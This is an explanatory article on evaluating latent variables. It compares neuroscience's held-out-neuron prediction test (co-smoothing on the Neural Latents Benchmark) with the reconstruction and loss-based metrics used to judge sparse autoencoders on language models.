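# Predicting held-out activity as a test of interpretability latents

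## Latents in brains and language models, and why they are hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. Much of the recent work on large language models relies on sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity in terms of learned variables called latents. One latent might become active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, another when the text is in Arabic. Neuroscientists similarly record from tens or hundreds of brain cells at once and fit models that summarise the recording with a few latents. Nobody in either field knows what the correct latents are, so researchers have to judge them indirectly. Neuroscientists often withhold part of a recording and score the latents by how well they predict it. Whether interpretability researchers should do the same depends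 on what the two kinds of latent have in common and on how a brain recording differs from a language model's activity.

### Units, activations and superposition

A unit is one measured element of a network, either a single recorded brain cell or one coordinate of a language model's internal activity. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. A unit's activation is its value on a given input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each layer's vector has 2,304 coordinates.

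The natural way to study such a network is to ask what each unit responds to, and many early researchers did this. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers found single units that respond to several kinds of thing, and that neuroscientists have found the same in brains. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

The usual explanation for language models is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. (A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that the network itself represents. The word "latent" refers to the variable a researcher's tool has learned, which may or may not match a feature.) Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write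 the hypothesis as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector with its $n$ coordinates, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The number of features $m$ is much larger than $n$, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero on any one input.

A toy example shows why individual units become hard to interpret. Two units can represent three features, say French text, dates and computer code, if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is then non-zero for all three features, so it has no single meaning, but the direction of the two-unit vector still identifies the feature if only one is present. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so superposition works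 only if features seldom occur together.

Real networks may be far more crowded. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test bed whose developers chose the true features, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The developers estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be similarly crowded with a billion features. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true of these networks or only useful, and they note that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

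### Latent variable models of brain recordings

In a typical experiment, electrodes in a monkey's cortex record spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons emit, while the animal reaches for a target. Researchers divide each attempt, or trial, into short time bins and count each neuron's spikes in each bin. The neurons' activity rises and falls in coordinated patterns. A latent variable model attributes these patterns to latents, variables that nobody measures directly and that are usually fewer than the neurons. Hurwitz, Kudryashova and colleagues (2021), in *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings*, review work on the motor cortex in which a few latents trace regular paths during arm reaches, and those paths stay stable over years.

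Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, set out the model as two maps. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = f(X;\,t), \qquad \mathbf{r}_t = g(\mathbf{z}_t)$$

$X$ is the table of spike counts for one trial, and its entry $X_{t,n}$ is the number of spikes from neuron $n$ in time bin $t$. The encoder $f$ turns the table into $\mathbf{z}_t$, the vector of latents at time $t$. The decoder $g$ turns those latents into $\mathbf{r}_t$, which holds an expected spike count for every neuron. The encoder takes the whole trial as input, so $\mathbf{z}_t$ can depend on later spikes, but the decoder uses only the latents of the current bin. When neuroscientists score a model by co-smoothing, they give $f$ only some of the neurons and compare the output of $g$ for the remaining neurons with their recorded spike counts.

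To fit the two maps, researchers usually treat each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many random events occur in an interval when their average rate is fixed. The loss is the negative log-probability of the counts that the electrodes picked up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t,n}\left( r_{t,n} - X_{t,n}\log r_{t,n} + \log X_{t,n}!\right)$$

The last term does not depend on the model. If the predicted count for a bin is 0.05 and the neuron stays silent, the bin adds 0.05 to the loss; if the neuron fires once, the bin adds about 3.05. Raising the prediction to 0.5 lowers the loss for a spike to about 1.19 but raises the loss for silence to 0.5. A model therefore does better by predicting higher counts when the neuron is likely to fire than by predicting them in every bin.

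These models differ mainly in what they assume about time. Some include an explicit rule for how the latents change from one moment to the next, and others require only that the latents vary smoothly. Hurwitz and colleagues explain that most models use a linear decoder because it forces the latents to carry more of the information about the joint activity. A very flexible decoder could make up for poor latents.

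### Sparse autoencoders for language models

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate set of latents. A classic autoencoder has fewer latents than inputs, so it has to compress. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have many more latents than inputs, but only a few can be active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the intuition that a single sentence contains only a few of the many concepts in a whole corpus of text.

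The encoder and decoder of a standard SAE are

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the language model's activation vector for one token, $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector of latents, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation vector. The SAE learns the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero, so a latent stays off until its input passes a threshold. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The rebuilt vector is a sum of dictionary directions, each weighted by the activity of its latent, plus the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.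 It has the same form as the superposition equation, with learned directions in place of the unknown $\mathbf{f}_j$.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over tokens. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of squared differences between the true and rebuilt coordinates. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily that sum counts. Without some limit of this kind, an SAE with more latents than units could copy its input perfectly and explain nothing. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ most active latents for each token.

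Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 latents per unit, giving dictionaries of 73,728 latents for a layer of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for a layer of Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta. They set the number of latents active on a token to between 80 and 320, less than half a per cent of the dictionary.

| | Latent variable model of a brain recording | Sparse autoencoder on a language model |
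|---|---|---|
| Input | Spike counts over a whole trial | One activation vector, for one token |
| Latents | Usually fewer than the neurons | Many more than the units, few active at once |
| Decoder output | Expected spike count of each neuron | The activation vector itself |
| Loss | Negative log-probability of the counts | Squared error, plus a penalty or limit on active latents |
| Main assumption | A few shared causes that change in an orderly way | Features that are directions and seldom occur together |

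### Stand-ins for the true latents

To check either kind of latent directly, a researcher would need to compare it with the true latents. Dabholkar and Barak write that there is no ground truth for the latents in brains, so neuroscientists test whether the latents predict data that the model did not receive. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, likewise writes that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so interpretability researchers rely on proxy metrics. The true features are known in artificial datasets such as *SynthSAEBench*, but success on those carries over to a real model only as far as the artificial data resemble it.

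A good fit to the data doesn't show that a model has found the right latents, because different latents can fit equally well. Multiplying a brain model's latents by any invertible matrix leaves every predicted spike count the same if the decoder undoes the multiplication. Narrowing the choice therefore requires assumptions, and in an SAE the main one is sparsity, which helps because a mixture of sparse latents is usually no longer sparse. Korznikov and colleagues call it a fundamental premise of the method that training for reconstruction and sparsity together will produce directions that match the network's own features, but the training process doesn't test whether they do.

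Researchers therefore need an outside standard for judging latents, and there are four main candidates. The first is whether a decoder can rebuild the original activity from the latents with little error. The second is whether people, or a language model acting for them, can understand what each latent responds to. The third, a causal standard, is whether removing or amplifying a latent changes the network's behaviour as its description suggests. The fourth, a predictive standard, is whether latents inferred from one part of the data predict units, moments or behaviour in a part the researchers withheld.

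The two fields weigh these standards very differently. Korznikov and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that researchers usually offer for an SAE: reconstruction, interpretability, causal editing, and sparse probing, which means classifying a labelled concept from only a few latents. None of these involves predicting units hidden from the encoder. In neuroscience, predicting held-out neurons is the main test in a widely used benchmark, *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021). Pei, Ye and colleagues wanted a measure that would not depend on the form of the model, because different assumptions can lead to quite different latent structures that all seem correct.

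### How brain recordings differ from model activations

Pei and colleagues compared their task to reverse engineering an artificial network. A researcher can learn how such a network works by studying the intermediate representations it computes between its input and its output. They described a brain recording as a set of observations of the intermediate representations in a biological network. They added that the biological task may be considerably harder, and their reasons are relevant to whether a test designed for brains would be informative about a language model.

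Neural activity is noisy. A monkey that makes the same reach twice does not produce the same spikes. The benchmark uses 5-millisecond bins, in which a neuron that fires ten times a second has an expected count of only 0.05, so most bins are empty and it is largely chance which ones contain spikes. A good model of such data should recover the underlying rates without reproducing every count. Recording also adds errors. Electrodes pick up several cells at once, and software has to assign each spike to a neuron. Hurwitz and colleagues report that different programs agree surprisingly little, and that their mistakes can create correlations between neurons that fire independently. A latent variable model could easily mistake such a correlation for the effect of a shared cause. A language model, by contrast, produces the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from small rounding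 differences. If an SAE fails to reconstruct part of an activation vector, the missing part is therefore something the model computed, not measurement noise.

Brain recordings also cover much less of the system than recordings of an artificial network can. The recordings in the benchmark contain between 54 and 182 neurons each. In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah estimates that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million. Olah notes that researchers can record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like. The benchmark's main reaching dataset has 2,869 trials, while Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens. Withholding a neuron imitates the usual situation in neuroscience, where electrodes miss nearly all of the brain's neurons. Interpretability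 researchers can look up the activity of any unit they withhold, so the test may still be worth running, but it needs a different justification.

Interventions are also far easier in a language model. Neuroscientists can silence or activate some neurons with light (optogenetics), but they rarely know the wiring around those neurons, let alone the strength of each connection. They also lose access to the cells when a probe comes out or an animal dies. In an artificial network, researchers can read every connection weight and set any unit to any value, and researchers in different places can study exactly the same network. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of a talk by Olah at that year's Cosyne neuroscience conference, adds that experimenters can freeze and reset a language model and run orders of magnitude more tests on it than on a mouse.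 Interpretability researchers therefore have a stronger alternative to prediction than neuroscientists do, because they can easily remove a latent's contribution (ablation) or add to it (steering) and observe the effect.

Even so, the two fields have been moving towards each other's methods. *Trading places*, a commentary for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, describes neuroscience as increasingly concerned with prediction and machine learning with causal explanation. The writer doubts that either shift will be enough, because prediction cannot fully replace explanation and interventions can also mislead, for instance by tying a function to the wrong part of a network. Another commentary in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, warns that a model trained on recordings from the motor cortex might predict held-out firing rates very well and still fail to reveal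 what the circuit computes. It also mentions researchers who trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on images of neural activity, and then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the transformer to look for features that people could interpret. However accurate the transformer's predictions were, the researchers still needed the autoencoder to find out what it had learned, and the autoencoder's latents need checking too.

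## How neuroscience scores latents by predicting held-out neurons

Neuroscientists test latents by predicting held-out neurons because a model with a separate latent for each neuron could reproduce every spike count without summarising the activity. In 2008 and 2009 Byron Yu and colleagues introduced Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA), which models each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of a few smoothly varying latents. To compare it with older methods, they left out one neuron at a time, inferred the latents from the remaining neurons, and measured the squared error in predicting the missing one. A latent that tracks only one neuron doesn't help in this test, because the other neurons carry no information about its value.

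Pei and colleagues describe co-smoothing as a generalisation of this leave-neuron-out error, and take the name from a 2011 paper by Jakob Macke and colleagues. In statistics, smoothing means estimating a quantity at one moment from data recorded before and after it; in co-smoothing, the data come from other neurons. The benchmark's version withholds a quarter of the neurons at once and replaces squared error with the probability that the model assigned to the recorded spikes.

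Before the benchmark, researchers had no common way to report such scores. Pei and colleagues listed more than thirty latent variable models presented at machine learning conferences since 2008. Fewer than half had a held-out-neuron score, and researchers who used the same dataset often used different parts of it or measured improvement over different baselines.

### From spikes to a score

The largest dataset in the Neural Latents Benchmark is MC_Maze. A monkey reached for targets on a screen, often around virtual barriers, while two electrode arrays recorded 182 neurons in its motor and premotor cortex. Pei and colleagues extracted the 700 milliseconds around the start of each reach and divided them into 140 bins. They reserved 574 of the 2,869 trials for testing and randomly chose 45 neurons to hold out, which left 137 held in.

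On the 2,295 training trials, modellers have the spike counts of all 182 neurons, so a model can learn how its latents relate to both the held-in and held-out neurons. On the test trials, they have the counts of only the 137 held-in neurons. The model infers latents from those neurons' spikes over the whole trial, and its decoder turns the latents into an expected count for every held-out neuron in every bin, about 3.6 million predictions in all. Until 2026, modellers uploaded these predictions to a server that stored the recorded counts and calculated the score.

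A held-out neuron is therefore one whose activity is missing on the test trials. The model has already had more than two thousand trials in which to learn that neuron's habits. (Few-shot co-smoothing, which Dabholkar and Barak propose, allows only a few.)

Duplicate neurons would make the test too easy. Two electrodes can pick up the same cell, and the sorting software may then list it as two neurons. With one copy held in and the other held out, a model could score well by copying spikes from one to the other. Pei and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between every pair of neurons and removed neurons until no pair's correlation was above a threshold.

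### What the neurons must have in common

Co-smoothing assumes that the latents that affect the held-out neurons also affect the held-in neurons, since otherwise no model could infer them from the held-in activity. In *Inferring Population Dynamics in Macaque Cortex*, Meghanath, Jimenez and Makin (2023) concede that predicting one neuron from a hundred others "might seem quixotic" in a motor cortex with tens of millions, but argue that the body parts this area controls can be described with hundreds of variables, not millions, and that neurons recorded together during reaching are strongly correlated. Pei and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail for some neurons, but cite evidence that latents are usually spread across many neurons.

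The score is misleading in two ways when held-in and held-out neurons don't share all their causes. If a held-out neuron has a cause of its own, every model scores lower, however good its latents are. And a model can miss a latent without lowering its score if that latent affects only held-in neurons.

Even shared information may be unevenly spread across neurons. In *STNDT*, Le and Shlizerman (2022) trained a transformer that learns, for each neuron, how much weight to give every other neuron. In its early layers, most of the weight fell on a small group of neurons that was nearly the same from trial to trial. Setting those neurons' activity to zero lowered the scores far more than zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The same neurons mattered to a second model that had no such weights. A co-smoothing score could thus depend on which neurons the random split holds in.

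### Bits per spike

The score compares a model's predictions with a simple alternative, which is to predict each neuron's mean rate in every bin. The log-likelihood $\ell(r)$ is the Poisson loss that researchers use to fit the models, with its sign reversed and only the held-out neurons on test trials included. A bin with recorded count $X$ and expected count $r$ therefore contributes $X\ln r - r$, plus a term that is the same for every model. With $\bar r_n$ for the mean count of neuron $n$ and $N_{\text{sp}}$ for the total number of spikes,

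$$\text{bits per spike} = \frac{\ell(r) - \ell(\bar r)}{N_{\text{sp}}\ln 2}$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms into bits. Dividing by the number of spikes prevents active neurons and long recordings from producing large scores merely because they have more spikes. A score of zero means the model predicted only as well as the mean rates, and a negative score means it did worse.

Suppose a neuron fires 0, 0, 2 and 2 spikes in four bins, a mean of 1, and a model predicts 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. In each silent bin, the model gains 0.5 over the mean because it predicted half a spike fewer. In each bin with two spikes, it gains $2\ln 1.5 - 0.5$, or about 0.311. The total gain is about 1.622, which equals $4\ln 1.5$. Divided by four spikes and by $\ln 2$, that gives

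$$\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585 \text{ bits per spike}$$

A good score requires both the timing and the overall level to be right, as other predictions for the same neuron show. Predicting exactly 0, 0, 2 and 2 would earn 1 bit per spike, the most possible here. Predicting 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with the high and low rates at the wrong times, would score −1. Predicting 1, 1, 3 and 3, with the right pattern but twice the overall rate, would score only 0.142.

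If the predicted counts add up to the recorded total, as they do in the first example, the score is the average of $\log_2(r/\bar r)$ over all spikes. A score of 0.346, which one of the first models achieved on MC_Maze, then means that when a neuron fired, the model's predicted rate was typically about 27 per cent above that neuron's mean. A score of 0.211 corresponds to about 16 per cent. These margins are limited because even the true firing rates do not determine which of the short bins will contain a spike.

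Nobody knows what score the true rates would get on a real recording. Pei and colleagues warn that absolute scores are hard to interpret, and hard to compare across datasets because the datasets differ in neuron count and firing rate. The score also treats spikes as Poisson events, independent of one another once the rate is fixed, but real neurons often fire in bursts or pause after a spike. Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, argue that a wrong assumption about this variability can distort the inferred latents. In their simulations of bursting and pausing neurons, a model with no explicit description of the noise recovered the latents better than a comparable model with one.

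### Time, behaviour and trial averages

One of the benchmark's three secondary metrics is forward prediction. The model receives the activity of the held-in neurons up to a certain moment and predicts the activity of all neurons, held-in and held-out, over the next 200 milliseconds. The score is again in bits per spike. This metric makes sense only when future activity can be predicted from past activity. That is largely true during a planned reach, but no model could predict the effect of an unexpected push on the monkey's arm.

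Behavioural decoding measures how well the predicted firing rates reveal what the animal was doing. For the reaching tasks, Pei and colleagues fit a linear regression from the rates to hand velocity on training trials, then apply it to test trials. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in velocity that the regression accounts for. They use a linear regression so that the decoder cannot make up for poor latents. They decode velocity rather than position because position changes so slowly that even heavily smoothed activity would predict it well.

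The remaining metric applies to tasks that repeat the same condition many times. Averaging a neuron's spikes over the repeats produces a peri-stimulus time histogram (PSTH), a standard picture of its typical response. The metric is the $R^2$ between these averages and the averages of the model's predicted rates. It measures how well the model captures the typical response, but not how well it captures differences between trials. In some brain areas, those differences may be an important part of the computation.

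### The first results

Pei and colleagues chose four main datasets in which prediction is difficult for different reasons, and held out about a quarter of the neurons in each. Three smaller versions of MC_Maze, with 100, 250 and 500 training trials, test how well a method performs with less data. The last two columns of the table below give co-smoothing scores for the simplest method they tried and for AutoLFADS, the strongest on most of the datasets.

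| Dataset | Brain area and task | Training / test trials | Held-in / held-out neurons | Smoothed spikes | AutoLFADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC_Maze | Motor and premotor cortex; planned reaches around barriers | 2,295 / 574 | 137 / 45 | 0.211 | 0.346 |
| MC_RTT | Motor cortex; continuous reaches to random targets | 1,080 / 271 | 98 / 32 | 0.147 | 0.192 |
| Area2_Bump | Somatosensory cortex; reaches, some after a push on the arm | 364 / 98 | 49 / 16 | 0.154 | 0.259 |
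| DMFC_RSG | Frontal cortex; reproducing a time interval | 1,006 / 283 | 40 / 14 | 0.120 | 0.181 |

The simplest method has no latents at all. It blurs each held-in neuron's spikes over time and fits a regression from the blurred spikes to the held-out neurons. Pei and colleagues could include it because the benchmark asks only for predicted rates, however a modeller obtains them. They also ran GPFA; a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), in which the latents follow one of several linear rules at a time; the Neural Data Transformer (NDT), which has no explicit rule for how activity changes; and AutoLFADS, an autoencoder built from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On MC_Maze they found:

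| Method | Co-smoothing (bits per spike) | Velocity decoding ($R^2$) | Match to trial averages ($R^2$) | Forward prediction (bits per spike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed spikes | 0.211 | 0.624 | 0.183 | – |
| GPFA | 0.187 | 0.640 | 0.518 | – |
| SLDS | 0.219 | 0.775 | 0.482 | −1.020 |
| NDT | 0.329 | 0.897 | 0.579 | 0.209 |
| AutoLFADS | 0.346 | 0.907 | 0.631 | 0.239 |

The two deep networks, NDT and AutoLFADS, score best on every measure. Pei and colleagues took the broad agreement between the measures as evidence that co-smoothing is valid in a well-structured task, and as a reason to use it where behaviour is harder to measure. On the frontal cortex data, only the deep networks beat smoothed spikes. The comparison supports using co-smoothing to tell weak models from strong ones, but it includes too few methods to show whether co-smoothing can pick the best latents among strong models.

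### Where the metrics disagree

Co-smoothing and decoding don't rank all five methods in the same order. GPFA does worse than smoothed spikes at co-smoothing (0.187 against 0.211) but slightly better at decoding (0.640 against 0.624). Pei and colleagues suggest that GPFA's rates change too slowly to follow the neurons but still carry the coarse pattern of the movement. When they blurred AutoLFADS's rates, decoding likewise improved and co-smoothing got worse.

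Smoothing helps because the regression decodes velocity from one moment of activity at a time. Meghanath and colleagues report that decoding from the raw spike counts of every MC_Maze neuron gave an $R^2$ of only 0.095, but smoothing the counts first raised it to 0.624. A large part of a good decoding score may therefore come from pooling evidence over time, which doesn't require capturing how the neurons work together. Smoothing loses little information about hand velocity, which changes gradually, but it removes the faster changes that can occur in a neuron's firing rate.

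Decoding also stops distinguishing between models once they are fairly good. Pei and colleagues trained 20 versions of LFADS, the model underlying AutoLFADS, and 20 of NDT, all with randomly chosen settings. Many reached a decoding score of about 0.9 and went no higher, while their co-smoothing scores varied widely. Co-smoothing evidently measures something about these models that decoding hand velocity does not. This could be neural computation largely unrelated to hand velocity, or fine detail in the firing that matters little for computation.

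The time-interval task produced a more extreme case. The monkey saw two flashes and had to respond after a delay equal to the gap between them. Earlier research had found that activity in this area changes more slowly when the monkey is about to wait longer, so the behavioural metric is the correlation between the speed of the predicted activity and the length of the wait. Strongly negative values are good. Soon after the first release, Pei and colleagues found LFADS models with a nearly perfect correlation but extremely poor co-smoothing. The poor co-smoothing showed that the behavioural score had almost nothing to do with the neural data. Every trial window ended exactly at the monkey's response, so a model could score well by predicting the same final burst of change on every trial. A longer wait added more slow moments before the burst, which lowered the average speed. A single neuron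 also dominated the estimate. The developers then varied the end of the window and switched to a different recording session.

After those repairs, the two measures still ranked models differently. Le and Shlizerman report that their best entry had the highest co-smoothing score on the task, 0.194, but a correlation of only −0.49. AutoLFADS had a lower co-smoothing score, 0.183, but a stronger correlation, −0.82. Smoothed spikes had a co-smoothing score of 0.120 and a correlation of −0.51, also slightly stronger than that of Le and Shlizerman's entry.

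### Higher scores, and fewer latents

The benchmark's developers also ran a competition. According to Neural Latents Benchmark's *Challenge Guidelines*, entrants competed on co-smoothing alone, and the company AE Studio won the first phase in January 2022. Its entry was an NDT with carefully tuned settings. Le and Shlizerman then extended the transformer so that it models relations between neurons as well as between moments. Their comparison on the hidden MC_Maze test data includes:

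| Entry | Co-smoothing | Velocity decoding | Match to trial averages | Forward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0.330 | 0.912 | 0.750 | 0.208 |
| AutoLFADS | 0.336 | 0.910 | 0.636 | 0.235 |
| AE Studio's NDT, several models averaged | 0.368 | 0.911 | 0.668 | 0.259 |
| STNDT, single model | 0.369 | 0.899 | 0.657 | 0.251 |
| STNDT, several models averaged | 0.386 | 0.910 | 0.669 | 0.269 |

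(AutoLFADS scores a little lower here than in the benchmark paper, which gives the mean of three runs.) MINT, a method that interpolates between typical patterns of activity from a library, has the lowest co-smoothing score of the five and the highest scores for decoding and trial averages. The highest co-smoothing score comes from averaging the predicted rates of many networks, each with its own latents. Averaging raised the score from 0.369 to 0.386, but it doesn't produce a single set of latents to interpret.

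Le and Shlizerman also compared 120 trained versions of their model. The training loss, which measures how well the model fills in randomly hidden spike counts, was a poor guide to all four benchmark metrics. The metrics agreed better with one another, so Le and Shlizerman chose their final models by co-smoothing score.

In July 2022, Purdue University's *Group places first in Neural Latents Benchmark competition* (2022) announced that Meghanath, Jimenez and Makin had won. They wanted to show that general-purpose networks could beat models designed for neural data. They trained an ordinary recurrent network to map held-in spikes directly to held-out ones. During training, they hid about a quarter of the held-in counts and had the network fill them in. On most datasets, this network outperformed every published single model they compared it with. A hybrid called TERN, which adds one transformer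 layer to a recurrent network, did even better. Its MC_Maze score was 0.376, below the averaged STNDT but above the single one. On MC_RTT and Area2_Bump, TERN alone beat the averaged STNDT.

Recurrent networks have a built-in tendency to relate each moment to the moments just before and after it, which a pure transformer has to learn from the data. Meghanath and colleagues think this tendency suits neural recordings, in which most correlations are brief, and that it matters because the datasets are small. As they increased the MC_Maze training set from 150 to about 1,250 trials, their transformer appeared to close some of its gap with the plain recurrent network, though its gap with TERN did not narrow.

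Having won, they argued that the benchmark should change. Their networks are discriminative, which means that they learn to produce one set of numbers from another and contain no model of how latents give rise to neural activity. Such a network may ignore some of the held-in neurons altogether if the rest are enough for the prediction. Researchers could call one of its hidden layers "latents", but the network has no account of which latent states are likely. Meghanath and colleagues proposed an additional measure, the free energy:

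$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(X\mid Z) - \log p(Z) + \log q(Z\mid X)\right]$$

$X$ is the recorded activity and $Z$ the latents. The first term is the length of a description of the spikes given the latents. The second is the length of a description of the latents themselves, so a model cannot score well by copying its input into them. The third subtracts the uncertainty in the encoder $q$, so that a model is not penalized for justified uncertainty about the latent state. A lower total is better. Nobody could calculate $F$ for the winning networks, because they have no $p(Z)$. This doesn't matter to a researcher who wants accurate predictions for unrecorded neurons, but for one who wants latents, the outcome of the competition is a serious objection to using co-smoothing alone.

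### After the leaderboard closed

According to its website, the Neural Latents Benchmark closed to submissions in January 2026, after more than four years and hundreds of entries, because its developers could no longer host the challenge. The leaderboard should stay visible. The developers published the previously hidden test data so that researchers can score models on their own computers.

They acknowledge that this makes it easier to overfit to the test data. The server limited how often a team could submit, but now a team can score thousands of versions and report the best. They hope researchers will instead use the convenience to report results from several random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training.

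That would help because recent improvements can be smaller than the variation between runs of the same method. Three runs of AutoLFADS on MC_Maze had a standard error of 0.005, which implies a spread of about 0.009 between runs, so the best of ten runs would beat the average run by about 0.013 by chance. The gap between TERN and the single STNDT is only half as large, and Meghanath and colleagues reported the best of ten submissions for each of their designs. Larger gaps are more reliable, and the ranking of the five original methods was stable when Pei and colleagues resampled the test trials a hundred times.

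Differences in bin width also make it hard to compare new results with old ones. Song, Keller and colleagues (2025) introduced a new model in *Langevin Flows for Modeling Neural Latent Dynamics*. Wizwand's *Neural latent variable modeling on MC-Maze*, a page that collects published results, lists its co-smoothing score as 0.364, compared with 0.360 for NDT and 0.355 for AutoLFADS. MINT again has the lowest co-smoothing score of these four methods and the highest scores for decoding and trial averages. These scores are for 20-millisecond bins, while the averaged STNDT scored 0.386 on 5-millisecond bins, so they don't show that the new model is worse than STNDT. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) also uses 20-millisecond bins. It describes a simpler kind of recurrent model that falls slightly short of LFADS and NDT on co-smoothing and matches them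 on velocity decoding.

Researchers have continued to use the benchmark since it closed. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) adopts its metrics for held-out neurons, velocity and trial averages, and Rosinski and colleagues kept MC_Maze's official split between held-in and held-out neurons. Members of the original group have since developed FALCON, which tests whether decoders keep working over long periods, and the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, for models of neural dynamics.

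*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) also extends co-smoothing to much larger recordings, with data from 139 mice and 276 brain regions. Models were trained on 126 of the mice and tested on the other 13, after further training on part of each new recording. Two of the tasks correspond to co-smoothing and forward prediction, and a different model scored highest on each. MtM, trained mostly to fill in missing neurons, scored 0.459 bits per spike on held-out neurons and 0.288 on future activity. NDT-Stitch, a version of NDT trained to fill in missing moments, scored 0.369 and 0.384. LFADS, trained on one recording at a time, beat NDT-Stitch on held-out neurons and MtM on future activity.

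In the same benchmark, Andre and colleagues tried to identify each neuron's brain region from the vector that each model had learned for it. They scored the results with F1, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 when every label is right. MtM had the best co-smoothing score in the study, but its vectors reached an F1 of only 0.137 with a linear classifier. Simple statistics about the intervals between a neuron's spikes, with no learned model, reached 0.263, and a method designed to recognise neurons across animals reached 0.616.

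## Reconstruction loss and how it differs from prediction

Interpretability researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they rebuild activation vectors, often on text that the SAE did not see in training. This test is weaker than the held-out tests of neuroscience that it resembles, because the SAE's encoder receives the whole vector that the decoder has to rebuild. In co-smoothing, one of those neuroscience tests, the encoder never receives the held-out neurons of a test trial.

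### Measuring the error

The mean squared error (MSE) between activation vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and their reconstructions $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the first term of an SAE's training loss. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error they would get from always predicting the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

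Subtracting the fraction of variance unexplained from 1 gives the variance explained. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses variance explained as its main measure of reconstruction quality and reports 0.9978 on test images. Researchers report such scores together with $L_0$, the average number of latents active on a token, because a low error is easier to reach with 2,000 active latents than with 50.

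Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, although the language model may depend on some directions much more than others. Researchers therefore also put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The model's own loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the rebuilt vector lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on that token rises by about 0.22.

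Some researchers convert this rise into a percentage called loss recovered. They measure how much the model's loss rises when the vector is set to zero, then calculate how much of that rise the SAE's reconstruction avoids. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, object that zeroing does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents for a layer of GPT-4, scored 98.2 per cent, but with its reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

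### The trade-off with sparsity

Allowing more active latents lowers the error, so researchers train several SAEs with different limits on the number of active latents and plot error against $L_0$. Each SAE gives one point on the curve, and a method whose curve lies lower has less error at every level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues used such curves to show that keeping only the $K$ most active latents gives less error at a given $L_0$ than the older penalty on the latents' sizes.

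They also fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it gives an FVU of about 0.42 with 32 active latents and 0.34 with 128. Part of this error shrinks as the dictionary grows. The rest depends only on the number of active latents, and would stay at about 0.20 with 32 and 0.18 with 128 however large the dictionary became.

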